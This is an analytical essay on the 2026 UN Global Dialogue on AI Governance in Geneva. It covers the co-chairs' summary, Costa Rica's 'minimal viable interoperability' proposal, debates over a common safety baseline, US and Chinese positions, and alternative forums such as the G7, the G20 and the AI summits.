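Before governments could pool reports about chatbots, as the WHO does for drugs, they would have to agree on what to count and where to send the reports. The Dialogue is the first forum on AI governance that the General Assembly has opened to every government, and several used it to ask for such agreements. Governments can use it to find out which proposals have wide support, but it cannot run a database or make anyone contribute to one, so somebody else has to carry the proposals out.

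### From submissions to summary

The first co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted for about six months before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

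Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts total attendance at over 3,000, while EJIL: Talk! puts it at over 4,200. The Panel presented its report on the first day, and participants discussed four themes: AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights.

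The organisers assigned the safety session two of the mandate's seven topics, safe AI and the compatibility of national rules, according to the United Nations' invitation to lead sessions. Much of the discussion was therefore about how to fit rules together, and less was about whether any particular rule prevents harm. There was also enough time for governments to state positions, but not for anyone to examine test results. The session lasted 175 minutes, so if all 163 delegations had spoken, each would have had about a minute. The moderator of the first panel limited speakers to three minutes, and the organisers collected other people's priorities on sticky notes.

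Session leaders reported back at the end of the second day, and the co-chairs then wrote their summary. At the Global Network Initiative's meeting the next day, participants complained that people cannot see how their contributions shape the outcome of multilateral work on AI. The complaint is reasonable, given that there were 1,500 submissions and one summary. A public table of the main requests and the co-chairs' response to each would partly address it.

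AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, the Center on International Cooperation reported. The Assembly's president then took a modest formal step on 16 October, appointing the co-chairs for the Dialogue's New York meeting in May 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion at which some experts thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only that one further meeting. But the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provide for a meeting every year. They fix the venue only for 2026 and 2027, and let the Assembly reconsider the arrangement when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

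### What the co-chairs recorded

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
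- Large gaps remain in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Safety is not one of the four. The closest points are the weighing of risks and the protection of children, and none of the four mentions tests, thresholds or incident reports. Safety gets little coverage for a theme that most groups outside government had ranked first, but this is less surprising in a text on where governments agree, since governments had ranked capacity-building first.

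The summary is not binding, so governments can ignore it without breaking a commitment. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

Child protection looks like the most promising subject for a firmer agreement. António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva, and three weeks earlier the G7 leaders had called for chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, according to Tanner and colleagues. Such a pledge could help the teenagers who use the homework app, provided it included a test. For example, developers could promise to have clinicians grade a sample of conversations with under-18s in every language they offer and to publish the results.

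### Costa Rica's "minimal viable interoperability"

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, opened the safety session by saying that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people follow them. According to the United Nations transcript, Bogantes Zamora said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China thus accounted for 88% of the total. The minister argued that whoever has the computers also has more influence over which risks and languages get measured.

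Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", a small set of things that every country would do in a compatible way while keeping its own laws. Before May 2027, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Each country could phase these in as its institutions allowed.

The arithmetic favours a shared reference. If 40 frameworks each needed a crosswalk to every other one, analysts would have to make

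40 × 39/2 = 780 crosswalks.

If each framework instead had one crosswalk to a common vocabulary, 40 crosswalks would be enough. But any comparison between two frameworks would then pass through two crosswalks, and errors would build up. Companies could use the common vocabulary to find the differences quickly, but lawyers would still have to check the ones that matter.

Shared terms are the easiest part, since ISO and the OECD have already defined many of them. Risk classes are harder. The United Arab Emirates' science and technology adviser told the session that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk". The EU mostly classifies AI by use, the United States leaves much to individual sectors and voluntary schemes, and some other countries require companies to register their algorithms. Governments will also be wary of saying that their middle risk class is equivalent to the EU's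 high-risk class, because a company or a court might then ask why the duties differ. They could avoid much of this by classifying the same ten example systems, such as a triage assistant and a CV-screening tool, and publishing the results side by side.

Latvia wanted incident reports to cover corrupted training data as well. Its delegate said that people gathering text for an open European model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network, and that there was no channel for warning other developers. A common report form could easily include a box for this. The form would also need a recipient, which Costa Rica did not name.

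Basic tests in many languages would take less work than one might expect. At 25 hours for each test of 300 conversations, covering 100 languages would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one doctor. Doctors who speak the languages would share that work. The tests would miss rare errors, but for most of those languages they would provide far more evidence than anyone has now.

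The mandate allows governments to discuss all of this and to endorse it in the "common understandings" that the 2027 co-chairs must seek, but it gives the Dialogue no staff to write or update the vocabulary. The UN Secretariat has to support both new bodies "within existing resources", so ISO, the OECD or a group of willing countries would have to do the drafting. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and led the session with Bogantes Zamora, closed it by asking for more continuity between meetings. Ten months is long enough for a shared glossary if somebody starts promptly, but probably too short for the rest of the package.

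Companies may settle some of these questions first. The head of a software firm said that the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to other programs, became the usual method worldwide within about 18 months of being announced. The early version had no proper way to check whether an agent had permission to act, and engineers had to add one later. Bogantes Zamora wanted agents to have verifiable identities and revocable permissions. Governments that want this would do better to send engineers to the groups writing such specifications now than to wait for a UN text.

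### A common safety baseline

Guterres told the opening session that governments had to get safety, human rights, capacity and transparency right, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). According to Finlay, Guterres also stressed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them. In November he called for a global safety framework that would apply wherever companies develop or use AI, as Emirates 24|7 reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

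In September, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay asked the UN for a "common reference baseline" that draws on human rights law, the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's Recommendation, and the ISO and NIST standards. They said this step had no downside. UN staff could compile the baseline within a few months, and a ministry writing its first AI law would find it useful.

Choosing what goes into it would be harder. If the baseline contained only what all six sources share, it could be very thin. Suppose that each source has an 80% chance of including a given safeguard. The chance that all six include it is

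0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26.

Nearly three-quarters of the safeguards would drop out. The real share would be lower because these texts borrow from one another, but safeguards are lost whenever every party has a veto. The Emirati adviser warned of this "lowest common denominator". If the compilers instead took the strictest version of each safeguard, some governments would object that they had never agreed to it. Of the six texts, only UNESCO's Recommendation has the backing of nearly every state.

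A compilation would also not be the kind of baseline Guterres described, because none of the six sources contains a maximum failure rate. To verify that a model met a common standard, governments would need an agreed test, laboratories with access to the model, and someone with the power to stop a release. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Qinghua Lu of the Panel similarly told the session that developers should not deploy a system whose risk exceeds a government's threshold. Under both proposals, the power to stop a release would have to come from national law.

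Governments can discuss a baseline at the Dialogue and could name it as a priority in their common understandings. The Dialogue's mandate does not provide for it to adopt standards, accredit laboratories or examine models. Guterres's proposal would therefore need a new decision by the General Assembly or action by governments elsewhere.

### Science, money and joint trials

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also asked for a formal route from the Panel into the Dialogue, because they think scientists and diplomats are working separately. The Panel already has to present its yearly report at the Dialogue, but governments hold their consultations on common understandings beforehand. The resolution requires the co-chairs to take account of earlier summaries and "contributions from other stakeholders", without naming the Panel. Nothing prevents the co-chairs from inviting Panel members to brief those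 consultations, which would be enough to meet the request.

Timing may be a bigger problem than access. If the Panel publishes its report shortly before the May meeting, as it did in 2026, governments will have done most of their consulting without it. The Panel could fill the gap with thematic briefs. According to Tanner and colleagues, it plans briefs on child safety and on how well governance instruments work, and both would be directly relevant to the proposals from Geneva. The risk in bringing the two bodies closer is that delegates bargaining over a sentence will be tempted to ask the Panel's co-chairs which side is right. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the evidence.

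The trust fund would pay for people from poorer countries and organisations to take part, as a similar fund does for the climate panel. The mandate encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, including for travel, as long as they do so publicly. The sums are small. Flying two people to New York from each of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven AI initiatives, at a guess of $5,000 each, would cost

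118 × 2 × $5,000 = $1.18 million.

A leading AI company could easily pay that sum, which is one reason for governments to pay it themselves. But money would not solve everything. A researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology who was due to speak in the safety session could not get a visa in time, and a colleague had to read the statement.

The last request was that a few countries connect their regulatory sandboxes. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay compared this to the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which financial regulators let firms test products in several countries at once. For instance, three health regulators could supervise a trial of the same triage assistant in Spanish, Latvian and Swahili, then publish one set of results. Each would need legal authority to run the trial and permission to share the company's data. They would not need UN approval, and they could present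 the results in New York as one of the "lessons learned" that the Dialogue exists to share.

### Who should write the rules

Pakistan objected to standards that a few states and firms "exported", and wanted countries to write safety norms under the UN, where all take part as equals. Its delegate also argued that a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess, and asked for shared tools and expertise so that developing countries can test AI systems themselves. Brazil agreed that the UN should have a central role and said that developing countries must not be "merely" rule takers. But it also insisted that compatibility should not restrict a state's right to choose its own rules.

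Australia, by contrast, wanted governments to build on existing international work instead of creating frameworks from scratch, and listed ISO's standards, the Hiroshima process and regional work by ASEAN and the African Union. In its submission, the OECD (2026) had also supported the aim of building on ongoing efforts. This approach is quicker and spares small ministries from following another process. But it also preserves the advantage of those who wrote the existing texts, which Pakistan objects to.

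The two positions are easier to reconcile for tests than for principles. Pakistani doctors could write several hundred questions in Urdu for an existing test method, and the results would count as much as those in English. Governments would share the method and the evidence, but each would decide what error rate to accept. This would also respect Brazil's concern for autonomy, although a developer would still face different limits in different countries.

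A few speakers wanted binding rules. Bangladesh called for a comprehensive framework that combines legal obligations with ethical standards. An academic from the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence asked for a new international instrument with mandatory minimum standards in every region. Aneja and Gupta similarly argue that the Dialogue should move towards enforceable limits on harms that researchers have already documented, but they acknowledge that the UN lacks the authority to turn a dialogue into enforceable commitments.

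The proposal for binding minimum rules has no forum for negotiation, and no one has shown that a majority supports it. Its supporters would have to persuade the General Assembly or another body to open treaty negotiations. The Council of Europe's convention is still four ratifications short of taking effect, even though its drafters had to satisfy far fewer governments. Ethiopia, which strongly supports the UN process, told the session that compatibility did not require a single global AI law.

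### The United States and China

More than 60 ministers attended the Geneva meeting, while the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. According to Tanner and colleagues, she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, so Aneja and Gupta go slightly too far in describing the United States as absent. A US executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and expressly ruled out any compulsory licence. An administration that rejects licensing at home is very unlikely to accept it from the UN, as Kratsios confirmed in September when he warned about a drift towards "global governance".

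China has been much warmer toward the Dialogue. At its launch in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the founding resolution "a significant step forward" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu*). He also urged equal participation and equal decision-making for all countries, and opposed the use of AI to maintain hegemony (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). This appeals to governments that share Pakistan's complaint. But China is also one of the two countries that develop most of the leading models, so equal decision-making would give Pakistan and Brazil a say over Chinese developers too. A better indication of China's position would be whether it let foreign evaluators test an unreleased Chinese model.

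Neither position rules out exchanging methods or sharing a glossary. A common threshold for releasing models would be harder to agree on, because it would restrict American and Chinese companies more than any others. The experts Tanner and colleagues consulted in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents with downloadable models.

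### Whether the instruments already exist

Finlay closed the safety session by saying that the world needs a foundation to build on and that "to a large extent, it already exists". CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 02* (2026) similarly concluded from the second day that AI governance had entered an implementation phase. If so, the Dialogue's limited powers matter less, because governments mainly need help applying what they have.

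Some of the gaps fit that description. The Emirati adviser pointed out that a country may regulate AI strictly in banking, because it already regulates banks, but have no oversight elsewhere because no agency is responsible. The country can fix this by deciding who is in charge, without a new framework. The Emirates merged three such mandates in June 2026. Hazard analysis methods and human rights treaty duties also exist already, but many governments have yet to apply them to AI.

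Other gaps remain because the rule, standard or method that governments would need does not exist. No rule obliges one government to warn another about a dangerous AI fault. Latvia found no shared standard for recording where training data came from. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, told the session that working tools already exist for some principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. It said that how to govern many agents interacting with one another is still an open research question.

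The existence of an instrument is also little evidence that it works, and people have rarely tested whether these ones do. Until someone tests them, a government that picks from the list is partly guessing, and faster implementation could spread useless procedures as easily as good ones.

### The military exclusion in practice

Negotiators broadened the exclusion of military AI while drafting the founding resolution. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June 2025 draft, applied the exclusion to the resolution itself. By 17 July, the United Nations text had extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. The Assembly's separate resolution on military AI, in the text listed under UNODA, excludes civilian AI.

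The limit matters most when an army is the first to notice a fault in a model that hospitals also use. Suppose military staff planning medical supplies find that the model confuses milligrams with micrograms. The Panel could not examine their evidence and would have to wait until the same error turned up in a hospital. A government could still volunteer a warning that describes the fault without saying where it was found. Armies are often reluctant to reveal which software they depend on.

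Several speakers wanted a wider scope. Pakistan asked for human oversight in "both civilian and security domains", South Africa noted that AI was spreading into defence, and Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening. Aneja and Gupta observe that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Dialogue. The mandate explains the absence of warfare but not of domestic surveillance, since police surveillance is usually civilian. Governments could put surveillance on the agenda in New York, but those that use AI to watch their own citizens have little reason to do so.

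### Other places to agree on rules

Governments that want faster or firmer results have several alternatives, although most of them leave out either China or the United States.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it has produced on AI | Are the United States and China both in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and civil society | A co-chairs' summary | Yes |
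| G7 | Seven large advanced economies | The Hiroshima code; declarations on child safety and other subjects | United States only |
| OECD | Mostly rich economies | Principles, a widely used definition, a reporting framework | United States only |
| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | The Seoul commitments and several declarations | Both have attended |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | The agreement itself | China only |
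| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | A non-binding declaration on supply chains | United States only |

The G7 can move quickly because it is small and its members think alike. At Évian in June 2026, its leaders had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other firms, access that the Dialogue cannot match. But the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, which the G7 had started and which now reaches well beyond it. France told the safety session in Geneva that 56 companies had signed up to the process's principles, and Japan added that about 70 countries and regions had endorsed them through a group of friends.

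The AI summits have produced the most specific promises from companies, but each host sets the agenda and chooses the guests, so the subject can change from one summit to the next. Britain called the first one, in 2023, to discuss safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 emphasized investment and public benefit, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its final declaration.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and wants its headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that experts saw few commitments in it so far, no Western members and few African ones. Pax Silica, led by the United States, is mainly about securing chips and minerals, not safety. Governments evidently do not feel they have to choose one venue. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June 2026, weeks before a Costa Rican minister helped lead the UN's safety session and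 El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the whole Dialogue.

One of the experts suggested that the UN's most plausible role is to coordinate what others already do. The UN's own record on coordination is mixed. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, UN agencies reported 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, but only 87 (14%) involved more than one agency. An online hub now lists the training and fellowships on offer, which should at least help ministries find them.

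Before the Geneva meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a more ambitious model for the Dialogue, a roadmap with detailed annexes that included minimum standards for governments that buy AI and a mechanism to make national rules compatible. The 2027 co-chairs could revive parts of it in their consultations. An annex on government purchasing would be a sensible start, because every ministry buys software and can require safety tests in its contracts without waiting for a treaty.

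Britain has since proposed another route. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its 21 members could agree on a text more easily than 193 states. The compact would overlap heavily with what Costa Rica and Guterres asked for, so British officials could save time by using the UN co-chairs' definitions. The G20 also has no inspectors, and its declarations do not bind its members. Pakistan would have no seat, and Eritrea would have one only through the African Union.
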